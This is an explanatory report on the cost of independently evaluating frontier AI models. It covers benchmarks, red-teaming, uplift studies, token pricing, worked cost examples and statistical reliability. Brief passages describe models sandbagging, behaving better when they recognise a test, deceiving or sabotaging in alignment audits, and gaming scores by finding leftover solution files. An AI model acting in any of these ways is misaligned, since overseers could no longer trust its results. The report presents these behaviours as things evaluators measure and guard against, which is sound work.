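# The cost of independently evaluating frontier AI models, and who can afford it

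## What an independent evaluation is and what has to be paid for

In an independent evaluation, a person or organization outside the company that trained an AI model tests the model, or examines how the company builds and uses it, and reports the findings. This report is about evaluations of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The company that trains a model is its developer, and the outside person or organization is the evaluator. The best-known developers of frontier models are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

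Developers test their own models too. A common objection to relying on those tests is that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence put it in a keynote summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Developers accept at least part of the case for outside evaluation. Their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that an outside body can confirm a company's results, test its claims by other methods, and supply expertise the company lacks, for instance on classified subjects.

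Four kinds of organization do independent evaluations. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models with public money. Nonprofits rely largely on grants and donations. They include METR, which measures what AI systems can do unaided, and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks before a model's release. University groups design many of the public tests and the methods behind them. Commercial firms sell testing as a service. Scale AI, for example, agreed to test models for the US institute, and argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be slow and expensive.

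### One test from start to finish

To test whether a new model can carry out a cyberattack, an evaluator might set up a few computers with known weaknesses, hide a short string of text (the "flag") on one of them, and instruct the model to break in and fetch it. Security professionals call this a "capture the flag" exercise. UK AISI uses the format extensively, partly because software can check whether the model found the flag.

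A language model by itself only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools (here, a command line), a memory of what it has tried, and a loop in which it acts, reads the outcome and acts again. An agent is a model working this way. A rollout is one attempt at one task, including all its intermediate steps. Evaluators run rollouts inside a sandbox, a set of isolated machines, so that the attack cannot reach a real target.

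Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and developers charge by the token. Most outside evaluators access the model through the developer's programming interface, or API. They pay as they go or use API credits, which are prepaid or donated.

A model's first attempts at a task often understate what it can do. It may refuse the request, misread the instructions or hit its token limit before finishing. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do by rewriting prompts, adding tools, allowing more tokens, switching off safeguards and sometimes training it further on similar tasks. The main official guidance on elicitation is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of institutes in nine countries and the European Union. It advises that evaluators need not always find the upper limit of a model's ability,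 only the level relevant to their question. Testing how a product behaves for ordinary customers, for example, calls for a different level of elicitation than testing what a well-funded attacker could do with it.

According to NTI (2026), a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, an evaluation result describes a specified system under a specified procedure, and the system includes the prompts, settings, scaffold, tools and safeguards as well as the model. If the developer changes the safeguards a week before release, the evaluator has a score for a slightly different system from the one the public will use, and may have to pay for the runs again.

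### Kinds of evaluation, from cheapest to dearest

The cheapest kind of evaluation is the question-and-answer benchmark, a fixed set of questions that the model answers once or a few times each. For the cyberattack case, these might cover software flaws and how to exploit them. Another language model usually grades the open-ended answers against a marking scheme that experts wrote. Evaluators can compare the resulting scores across models, but the scores measure only what a model knows, not whether it could use that knowledge to break into a system.

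An agent benchmark, like the capture-the-flag exercise, is a set of tasks in which the model acts over many steps. It produces a success rate and transcripts that show where the attempts failed. The attempts are long, and somebody has to build and maintain the machines.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model or bypass its safeguards. They produce worked examples of failures and an expert judgement of how serious they are. The coverage is narrow. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which describes UK AISI's practice in 2024, notes that red-teamers usually test each scenario only once.

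An uplift study is an experiment in which one group of people attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it without the model, using only a search engine, for example. It estimates how much the model adds to what a novice attacker could already do, which is often what a government most wants to know. The researchers have to recruit and supervise participants and find tasks that resemble the dangerous ones without being dangerous.

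An alignment audit examines what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. The auditors look for behaviour that the developer did not intend, such as deceiving users or sabotaging work. They place the model in staged situations and, where the developer permits it, examine its internal workings. They then list the behaviours they find, with evidence of how often each occurs. The main difficulty is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise one without saying so.

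The last kind is assessment inside the company. An embedded evaluator, who works within the developer with access close to an employee's, examines the organisation as well as the model, including who can use the model before release, what the monitoring systems miss, and how staff respond to alarming behaviour. The evaluator then judges whether the company's precautions work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint (the saved copy of the model the developer is about to release) come too late for some risks. A model can do harm while the developer's own staff are using it, months before the public sees it. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it does this work itself, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

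The order is rough, and a big agent benchmark may well cost more than a few days of red-teaming, but UK AISI's practice in 2024 supports most of it. The institute sorted its work into tiers. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Tests with manual elicitation and some expert probing took one to two weeks, and full red-teaming and uplift studies could take several weeks. A worrying result in one tier triggered the next. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's evaluation institute gives similar advice to evaluators short of money, which is to start with light tests and go deeper only if those pick up a signal. The tiers did not cover alignment audits or assessments inside a company, which are likely to cost more because they need deeper access and senior people for longer.

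An evaluator can also check the developer's tests instead of building new ones. OpenAI lists these "methodology reviews" as one of its three forms of outside testing, alongside independent evaluations and probing by subject experts. Reviewing a test on paper is comparatively cheap, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that it cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test, and that full replication takes substantial time and computing. Reviewing also requires different skills from testing. Buck, of the research nonprofit Redwood Research, separates generating facts about a model from analysing existing evidence, and doubts that one organisation should necessarily do both. If he is right, an organisation with a good hacking laboratory may still need to pay for the expertise to judge a company's safety case.

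### The items on the bill

Six items recur in nearly every budget.

| Item | In the cyberattack test | When the evaluator pays |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the test | Building the target machines, writing the tasks, measuring how well people do on them (the human baseline) | Once, then again when the test wears out |
| Running it | Tokens for every rollout, and computers to host the sandbox | With every model |
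| Checking the results | Reading transcripts, catching faults and cheating, comparing automatic grades with human ones | With every model |
| Staff | Security specialists, engineers, statisticians, managers | All year, including between models |
| Security | Protected systems for unreleased models and dangerous material | Heavily at the start, then for upkeep |
| Obtaining access | Negotiation, legal work, technical meetings with the developer | With every developer, often with every model |

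Designing the test is the closest to a fixed cost. If a test costs F to build and R to run and check on each model, and n models are tested before it wears out, the cost per model is F/n + R. Each model's share of the building cost is therefore ten times higher for a test used on two models than for one used on twenty. A test wears out when the best models all score near the top, which evaluators call saturation, or when its questions leak into training data, so that later models have in effect already seen them. Both reduce n, so rapid progress in AI raises the cost per model even if the price of computing stays the same.

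Elicitation adds to both parts of the cost. Prompts that work well for one model may work badly for the next, so evaluators have to repeat the work. They also need separate tasks for tuning the prompts, because tuning on the tasks used for the final score would make that score too high. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests tuning on 70–80% of the items and keeping 20–30% for the final score. An evaluator who wants to score a model on 30 break-in tasks not used for tuning would therefore have to build between 100 and 150, though the proportions matter less when the set is very large.

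Evaluators can do some of the recurring work early. In 2024 UK AISI designed and approved its tests, and drafted its reports, before it received the model. This makes sense when the developer allows little time for testing before release, but it means paying staff to prepare for a model they have not seen.

### What makes a result credible

A credible result needs adequate access, enough runs, competent staff and freedom to publish.

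Access comes first because it limits what the other three can achieve. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, cites METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR said that it had limited access to information about the model and warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance. Better access costs the evaluator money even when the developer provides it for free, because someone must negotiate the terms, connect the systems and satisfy the developer that its secrets are safe. UK AISI, for example, commissions regular attempts to break into its own systems, restricts each project to named staff, and gives every company and pre-release exercise a code name.

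A model can behave differently each time it attempts a task, so evaluators need to repeat each task. If a model succeeds at a given break-in one time in ten, a single rollout will fail 90% of the time, and ten rollouts will all fail about 35% of the time. Running forty tasks ten times with each of two scaffolds takes 800 rollouts, and the evaluator pays for the tokens in every one.

An evaluator needs competent staff to turn logs into findings. Models sometimes score well by finding a solution file left in the sandbox or looking up the answer online, and someone who knows the field has to catch this in the logs. That person also has to distinguish a model that cannot do the task from one that failed because a tool was broken. The Frontier Model Forum describes people who combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a risk as scarce, and their scarcity makes them expensive to hire.

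Freedom to publish costs money. The evaluator needs lawyers to resist a broad confidentiality agreement, and experts to separate what the public should see from what would help an attacker. It also needs enough financial reserves to survive a dispute with a developer that dislikes the report.

Credibility overlaps with independence, which concerns who has power over the evaluator. The fullest recent statement of what independence requires is the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories. Under its terms, a frontier developer may not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings. The evaluator must keep full editorial control and disclose its conflicts of interest. The terms do not forbid a developer from paying for the work.

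Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the forum's twelve member organisations share funders and former staff with the AI industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the employment check in AEF-1, the forum's detailed standard, misses pending job offers, and that the standard cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited to the next evaluation. The second gap is harder to close, because rules on ownership and payment do not stop a developer from denying an evaluator future access.

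### What money cannot buy

Anyone with a budget can buy tokens, hire engineers and rent computers. Evaluators need little else to test models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are free to download, so CAISI could evaluate models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without asking for special access. Most frontier models are closed, and their developers decide what access evaluators get. UK AISI wanted a "helpful only" version of each model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests, as well as the ability to switch safeguards off and regular talks with the company's own testers. An ordinary customer cannot buy that package. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), safety testing still depends on companies choosing to work with outsiders.

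Access alone is not enough either, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. An evaluator with a desk at the company but no staff to read the logs will learn little. But more resources do not increase what a developer chooses to show. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the terms appeared much more restrictive than Altman's promise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of assessors and welcomed a step that nobody had forced OpenAI to take, but judged that it did not meet the promise.

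## The price of running one test on one model

Once an evaluator has a test and access to a model, a short sum gives the price of one pass through the test:

cost = tasks × (input tokens per task × input price + output tokens per task × output price) + machines + grading

Input tokens are everything the model reads, such as instructions, files and the results of its earlier actions. Output tokens are everything it writes, including reasoning that the evaluator may never see. Developers price each per million tokens, and output usually costs several times as much as input. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the technology news site The Decoder reports prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Machine costs cover the computers that host the sandbox, plus specialised chips if the task involves training a model. Grading costs almost nothing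 when software can check the answer, as with the flag in a hacking exercise, but using a language model to grade long answers adds its own token costs.

Most of the tokens in an agent test are input. A language model keeps no memory between turns, so the scaffold typically sends it the full record of the attempt again on every turn. Suppose each turn adds 1,500 tokens to the record. The model reads 1,500 tokens on the first turn, 3,000 on the second, and about 157,500 in total over 14 turns. Over 28 turns it reads 609,000, so doubling the length of an attempt nearly quadruples the input. Developers partly offset this by charging less for "cached" input, which is text the model has processed recently. At the time of the experiments in *SecProbe* (2026), a cybersecurity test for coding agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.20 per million fresh input tokens and $0.02 per million cached ones.

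### A worked example

EarthVerse, a benchmark from August 2026, gives an agent a folder of reports, station records and satellite data about a real disaster and asks it to work out what happened. The benchmark measures scientific ability rather than danger, but *EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives token counts and costs for ten models. It reports that Fable 5 used about 161,600 tokens per task and that the run cost about $3,272. That is 65.4 million tokens across 405 tasks, at $50 per million.

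The published cost is too high because it prices every token at $50 per million, the rate for output. In the team's follow-up experiments, about 95% of the tokens were input. If Fable 5 had the same mix, its 62.2 million input tokens would cost $622 at $10 per million, and its 3.3 million output tokens would cost $164 at $50 per million. The total would be about $785, a quarter of the published cost, before any discount for caching. But the published cost also leaves out machines and the language model that graded the answers.

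Grading can be a large share of the bill. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of long web searches, applies the token formula separately to each model, including the graders. Of its $2,943 budget, about $1,812 went on collecting the answers and $1,131 on grading them. The grading costs covered writing the marking schemes, checking sources and running two judge models and an arbiter. PaperBench, in which an agent replicates 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, has 8,316 marking criteria. Based on the figures in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), running it on OpenAI's o1 cost about $8,000, and grading with a small judge model added $1,320. Grading with o1 itself would have cost about $16,600, about twice as much as running the test.

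Published totals cover different costs, and most cover too few. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests agents on attacking and defending computer systems, counts the cost of tokens and paid look-ups, which range from half a cent for a web search to $1.29 for the ownership history of a web address. It leaves out machines, storage and the time analysts spent reviewing results. Many evaluations disclose no cost, according to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, which gives Google credit for reporting that an agent built an operating system for $916.92 using 2.6 billion tokens. That works out at 35 cents per million tokens, presumably because of a cheap model, heavy caching or both. An estimate based on a token count and a list price can therefore be far off.

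### What past runs have cost

The most detailed public accounts come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project that runs many agents through the same tests with the same software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of 21,730 rollouts, with nine models on nine benchmarks, at about $40,000. The rollouts used 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 each. OpenAI donated API credits for its own models, so the team probably paid less than $40,000 in cash. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a later figure of about $46,000 for 242 complete agent runs. That figure is a recount of HAL's own data after the leaderboard had grown, although Hugging Face calls it an independent reproduction.

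The largest recent cost is for AutoformBench, a mathematics test from Meta and several universities. An agent receives a theorem from an advanced textbook and has to prove it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of $125,606 for running nine models once on each of 341 tasks, or 3,069 runs in total. This figure was calculated from token counts and public prices, not invoices.

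| Test | What the model has to do | What the sum covers | Total | Per attempt | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL (2025) | Coding, web browsing, science, customer service | 9 models, 9 benchmarks, 21,730 rollouts | About $40,000 | $1.84 | Recorded by Kapoor and colleagues |
| GAIA (2025 models) | Answer questions that need web search and reasoning | One agent, all tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 | – | HAL records, compiled by Hugging Face |
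| MLE-bench (2024 model) | Enter 75 machine-learning competitions | One agent, one pass | About $5,500 | $73 | Estimate by Hugging Face |
| PaperBench (2024 model) | Replicate 20 research papers | One agent, one pass, with grading | About $9,500 | $475 | Estimate by Hugging Face |
| EarthVerse (August 2026) | Investigate disasters from raw data | Fable 5, 405 tasks | $3,272 at most | $8.08 at most | Token counts at output price, from Cui and colleagues |
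| SecProbe (September 2026) | Cybersecurity tasks in software projects | 9 models, 2 scaffolds, 353 tasks | About $5,000 | $0.79 | Advance estimate in *SecProbe* |
| AutoformBench (November 2026) | Prove theorems in Lean | 9 models, 341 tasks | $125,606 | $41 | Token counts at list prices, from Arnal and colleagues |

All of these except SecProbe test general capability, but they use the same setup as tests for dangerous abilities, so their prices indicate what such tests cost. SecProbe is the closest to the break-in test described earlier. MLE-bench and PaperBench measure skill at AI research, which matters to safety evaluators because a model with enough of this skill could speed up AI development.

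The prices for MLE-bench and PaperBench are out of date because they are based on o1 and its preview version, 2024 models that no one would choose now. GAIA's highest figure comes from OpenAI's o3, whose price fell by 80% after its release. High bills are not new, however. HELM, a set of question-and-answer tests that Stanford released in 2022, cost between $85 and $10,926 in API fees per model.

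In AutoformBench, failed runs made up only 45% of the runs but 61.8% of the spending. A failed run cost $57 on average and a successful one $28, because an agent stops when it finds a proof but can otherwise keep trying until it reaches the limit of $200 per task. The rules also made failed runs more expensive by rejecting most attempts to give up before the agent had spent a tenth of its budget. The 59 theorems that no model proved cost nearly $30,000.

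The same pattern probably holds for safety evaluations. A model's failure is often the reassuring result, but only if the model had a fair chance to succeed. Showing that a model cannot carry out an attack is therefore likely to cost more than showing that it can.

Costs of this size already prevent some tests from being run. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model in their study, on Online Mind2Web, their most expensive benchmark, because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as the rest of the study combined. Smaller groups cut back at much lower costs. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025), written by the maintainers of a test library created with UK AISI, reports that volunteers checking a new test often run a random sample of it, costing at most $100 or covering 10–20%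 of the data.

### Why the same test can cost $40 or $3,000

The model's price per token makes the biggest difference. On the same 405 EarthVerse tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash used more than twice as many tokens as Fable 5, but its tokens were so cheap that its run cost $44, while Fable 5's cost about 74 times as much. The exact ratio is unreliable because both figures apply the output price to every token. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), which counts cached input separately, found a similar gap when it ran models through a common set of tests. In June 2026, the average task cost $3.25 with Fable 5, $1.78 with Claude Opus 4.8, $0.99 with GPT-5.5 and $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

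The price also depends on the scaffold, which determines how many turns the model takes and how much it reads on each. Kapoor and colleagues give an example from Online Mind2Web, where one agent cost $171 and another $1,577, though their accuracy differed by no more than two percentage points. The agents used different models (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) as well as different scaffolds, so the scaffold may not explain the whole gap. EarthVerse offers a cleaner comparison because it ran the same model, GPT-5.5, in two scaffolds. The model used 37,900 tokens per task and scored 68 on the main metric in GeoMMAgent, which stopped after five rounds. In EarthVerse's own scaffold, it used 224,900 tokens per task, about six times as many, and scored 78.

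Most recent models also let the user choose how long the model reasons before acting. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a November test of agents doing office work in a simulated organisation, going from the lowest to the highest setting raised the cost of a run from $1.05 to $7.54 for Claude Fable 5.2 and from $1.70 to $7.33 for GPT-6 Astra. At their highest settings, models produced up to 57 times as many reasoning tokens and took up to 3.8 times as many turns. An evaluation that reports a model's name but not its reasoning setting therefore omits a potentially large factor in the cost.

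Tests that involve training models have a computing cost that cheaper tokens don't reduce. MLE-bench gives the agent 24 hours on a graphics chip for each of 75 competitions, or 1,800 chip-hours. At $1.50 an hour, this comes to $2,700, about half the total cost of the test. METR's RE-Bench, which sets seven AI research problems with a limit of eight hours each, takes 56 to 336 hours on more powerful chips for one pass, or $140 to $840 by Hugging Face's estimate. The extreme case is The Well, which tests models that simulate physical systems, not frontier language models. Evaluating one new design takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each, far more computing than training the model once. PaperBench has a version that skips running the replicated code. It costs less than half as much, but it doesn't test whether the replication works.

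### What extra spending buys

Higher spending often does not improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues made 36 comparisons between a lower and a higher reasoning setting, and in 21 of them the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The most expensive model they tested offered the best accuracy for its price on only one benchmark. On GAIA, one agent using o3 cost $2,828 and answered 28.5% of the questions correctly, while another agent cost $1,686 and answered 57.6% correctly.

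Those results are from 2025, and the reasoning settings were modest by current standards. The "high" setting for the Anthropic models was 4,096 tokens. Newer evidence is more mixed. *CoworkerBench* reports that the highest setting raised the pass rate by 26 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 and by 13.5 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, but it reports no such gain for Fable 5.2, whose cost rose sevenfold.

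EarthVerse suggests one reason for the difference. When Cui and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a fixed summary of the evidence, raising its reasoning setting from none to high lowered its score from 43 to 26. When the model could open files and redo calculations as it worked, the same change raised its score from 51 to 74, though the score fell to 69 at the highest setting. Extra reasoning seems to help when the model can use it to look something up or correct a mistake, but may otherwise just reinforce the first error.

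More expensive models don't reliably score higher either. On AutoformBench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash proved 180 theorems for about $4,000, while the other eight models cost about $15,200 each on average. Four of those eight proved fewer theorems than DeepSeek, and Fable 5 proved one more. But GPT-6 Astra proved 281, including 66 that no other model proved. An evaluator who tested only the best-value model would have missed those 66.

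An ordinary customer can reasonably stop at the model and setting that give the most for the money, but a safety evaluator testing what a well-funded attacker could do must also try more expensive settings. Nobody knows in advance which of them will produce the highest score, so the evaluator will waste some money finding out.

### Cheaper capability, dearer frontier

Whether testing is getting cheaper depends on what an evaluator holds constant. METR (2026) distinguishes between the lowest spending needed to reach a fixed score and the score a model gets at a fixed, high level of spending. Reaching an old score has been getting cheaper quickly, but finding out what the newest models can do has been getting more expensive.

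In *The Price of Progress* (2026), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured both trends from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated the price of each run by multiplying the number of tokens the model had used on each of three benchmarks, as recorded by the research group Epoch AI, by archived token prices. To find the trend at a fixed score, they fitted an equation relating the logarithm of a run's price to the model's score and the date, in which the coefficient on the date shows how fast the price falls. Their main sample includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

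On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5). On competition mathematics, it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the estimated factor was 4.7 (0.7 to 32), but this is based on 13 data points, and the price may not have fallen at all. The paper's overall estimate is that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The decline is least certain for software repair, which is the closest of the three to the agent tests that safety evaluators use.

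Over the same period, running the record-holding model became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. That range is even rougher, because only five to seven models on each benchmark count as record-holders. The two findings are compatible. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which token prices fall tenfold, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing. The old score then costs a tenth as much as before, while the new record costs ten times what the old one did.

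Prices in 2026 fit the first trend well. The software developer Simon Willison reproduces a chart from Artificial Analysis that plots models' scores on the company's index against their cost per task. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scores 50 at about $0.028 per task, while models of similar or lower ability cost ten times as much. In June, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 at $0.04 per task.

The second trend is less regular. Fable 5 took first place in June at nearly twice the cost per task of Opus 4.8. But later that year Claude Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on a test of analysing large collections of business files, and The Decoder reports that it cost $17.79 per task, against $22.30 for Fable 5. In November Google's Gemini 4 Neon slightly outscored its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, at about 17% lower cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis. A new model can therefore be cheaper to test than the one it replaces,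 so an evaluator should not budget for a fixed rise with every release.

Harder tests also raise costs. Evaluators often replace a saturated test with a longer one. In June Artificial Analysis removed one saturated test from its index and raised the limit in another from 100 turns to 250. Its page *Claude Fable 5.1*, on a model released in September, lists a cost of $10.85 per task, compared with $3.25 for Fable 5, though the token prices are identical. The index appears to have changed between the two results, since the newer model scores 50 and the older one scored 60. The two costs therefore can't be used to compare the models, but they suggest how much a harder set of tests can add.

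### The case for paying early

In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (2025), Ben Cottier, who has studied AI prices at Epoch AI, observes that reasoning models do better on many tasks when more money is spent on running them. An expensive run can reveal an ability that a cheap run of the same model does not. The price of that ability then falls quickly, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year, he estimates, depending on the task and the level of performance. A great many people will soon be able to do what only a rich user can do today. Evaluators who test only at today's ordinary budgets will learn about the ability when everyone else does, too late to prepare. Cottier thinks that thorough and timely testing might cost "on the order of millions of dollars per year".

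If the price of an ability falls by a factor of r each year, an evaluator who wants to know what B dollars per attempt will buy in t years should spend about B × r^t per attempt now. At the 5- to 10-fold annual decline that Gundlach and colleagues found, an evaluator who wants to see what $10 will buy in two years would budget $250 to $1,000 per attempt. At the same rates, AutoformBench's limit of $200 per task corresponds to roughly $20 to $40 a year later.

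AutoformBench also shows how short the delay can be. Fable 5, released in June 2026, proved 181 theorems, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in September, proved 180. On the theorems that all nine models proved, Fable 5 typically cost 8.6 times as much as the cheapest model, which was DeepSeek for about two-thirds of them. Anyone who paid for the Fable 5 runs in June would have had three months' warning of what a far cheaper model could do. This is only one test, in mathematics, where developers compete hard.

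The argument is weakest on how fast prices will fall. An ability that costs $200 per attempt today would cost $20 to $40 in a year on Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, and 22 cents at the fastest rate in Cottier's range. Cottier says in the talk that it is unclear whether prices will keep falling this fast. Neither set of estimates covers tests of dangerous abilities, so applying them to hacking or biology assumes that those abilities get cheaper as quickly as answering science questions and doing mathematics.

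It is also hard to know when to stop spending. A common approach is to raise the budget until the score levels off, but METR points out that this gives no clear answer if the score never levels off. The rule above gives a stopping point only if the evaluator has decided whose budget matters and how far ahead to look. A government worried about a hostile state should test at a high budget anyway, because such a state can already afford it.

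An expensive success is also more informative than an expensive failure. If a model completes an attack for $1,000, the evaluator can reasonably expect others to do it for much less before long. If the model fails at $1,000, the result applies only to that model and scaffold, and a better model may succeed within months. Failed runs tend to cost the most, so an evaluator who follows Cottier's advice will spend much of the money on tests that must be repeated with the next release. I think the advice is still right for the few abilities where early warning would change what a government or developer does. For other abilities, an evaluator can wait for the price to fall.

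## What it costs to make a result reliable, and how far the bill can be cut

Most published prices, including the $40,000 for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, cover one pass through each test, and one pass leaves a wide margin of error. If a model passes a share p of n unrelated tasks, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error measures how much the score would typically change if the evaluator drew a different set of similar tasks. A model that passes 50 of 100 tasks has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the model's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the same figures to show that another model that passes 52 tasks is not reliably better.

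Halving the standard error of a pass rate takes four times as many tasks. At a 50% pass rate, a standard error of 1 percentage point requires 2,500 tasks. Seven of the tests on the Princeton leaderboard have between 45 and 307. Published rankings often don't account for this error. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a statistics library for evaluators, reanalyses one public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

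The formula also underestimates the error when tasks are related. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions about it wrong, so the true standard error was three times what the simple formula gives. The test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many unrelated questions. A hacking test with ten tasks on each of ten simulated networks probably has the same weakness.

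### What repeats can and can't fix

A score varies for two reasons. The model may do better or worse on another attempt at the same task, and the evaluator may have picked unusually easy or hard tasks. If the evaluator runs each of n tasks K times, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is

variance = (variation between tasks + variation between runs/K)/n

More repeats shrink only the second term. More tasks shrink both.

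Miller considers a case where task difficulty is spread evenly, from tasks the model never passes to tasks it always passes. The variance between tasks is then 1/12 and the variance between runs is 1/6. With 100 tasks, the standard error falls from 5 points with one run to 4.1 with two, 3.5 with four and 3.2 with eight. More runs cannot bring it below 2.9. Running 200 different tasks once each also gives an error of 3.5, with half as many runs in total as running 100 tasks four times. But someone must design and check the extra 100 tasks, while repeats need only tokens and machine time.

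Comparing two models on the same tasks costs less than measuring either one precisely, because the choice of tasks affects both scores. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that a gap between two models must reach 11 points to be significant if the evaluator treats their scores as separate. Analysing the differences task by task lowers this to 8 points at no extra cost, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Detecting small gaps still takes a large test. In another of Miller's examples, detecting a 3-point difference four times out of five takes about 970 questions, even with no variation between runs.

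Adding poor questions to a test helps less than adding good ones. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that on some benchmarks the benefit of adding questions fades after about 1,000. A 300-question sample of an established science test gave steadier scores than a machine-written test of more than 30,000 questions.

A small pilot can show how many repeats are worth paying for. *Our Experience Running Independent Evaluations on LLMs* describes a project whose team wrote 105 university-level mathematics problems in Spanish. Averaging two runs removed most of the changes in rank, and a third run mainly narrowed the error bars. The project cost about $2,040 excluding salaries, of which only $290 was for computing. This low cost is encouraging for small groups, though long agent tasks cost far more to repeat.

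When an evaluator cares about only one task, such as whether a model can take over a replica of a specific company network, variation between tasks doesn't matter. The evaluator should then spend the whole budget for repeat runs on that task.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average pass rate of 60% could mean that a model always passes the same 60% of tasks, or that it passes every task 60% of the time. To tell these apart, *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds on all k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts.

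*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench when measured on one attempt, but on only 25% when it had to succeed in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts on only about 2% of them (0.61⁸). So GPT-4o was reliable on roughly a quarter of the tasks and inconsistent on many of the others, which the single-run score could not show.

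Newer models' results still vary from one attempt to the next, some far more than others. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models 20 times on each of 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of attempts and succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of the tasks. For Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. The gap between the two models was about 9 points on a single attempt and about 30 when all 20 had to succeed. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

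The right measure depends on whom a failed attempt harms. A hacker who can try again unnoticed needs to succeed only once, so pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is the better guide to that danger. A company that lets an agent handle refunds, or relies on a safeguard to refuse dangerous requests, needs the system to work every time, so the chance that all k attempts succeed is more useful. The same repeated runs give both figures.

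Hugging Face calculates that running everything eight times would raise the cost of the Princeton leaderboard's sweep from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of testing one agent on PaperBench from $9,500 to more than $75,000. In Miller's example, eight runs reduce the standard error by only 35%, while eight times as many tasks would reduce it by 65%. Repeating runs is therefore a poor way to get a more precise average, but it is the only way to measure consistency. The Princeton leaderboard's team has paused tests of new models to work on reliability.

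### Budgets too small to find the ability

Repeating a test doesn't help if every run stops too early. Evaluators usually cap the tokens or turns in each attempt to control costs, and a model that hits the cap is marked as failing. For UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), UK AISI and the security company Irregular raised those caps on some of their private hacking tests. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The scaffold let the model condense its earlier work so it could continue past its memory limit. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

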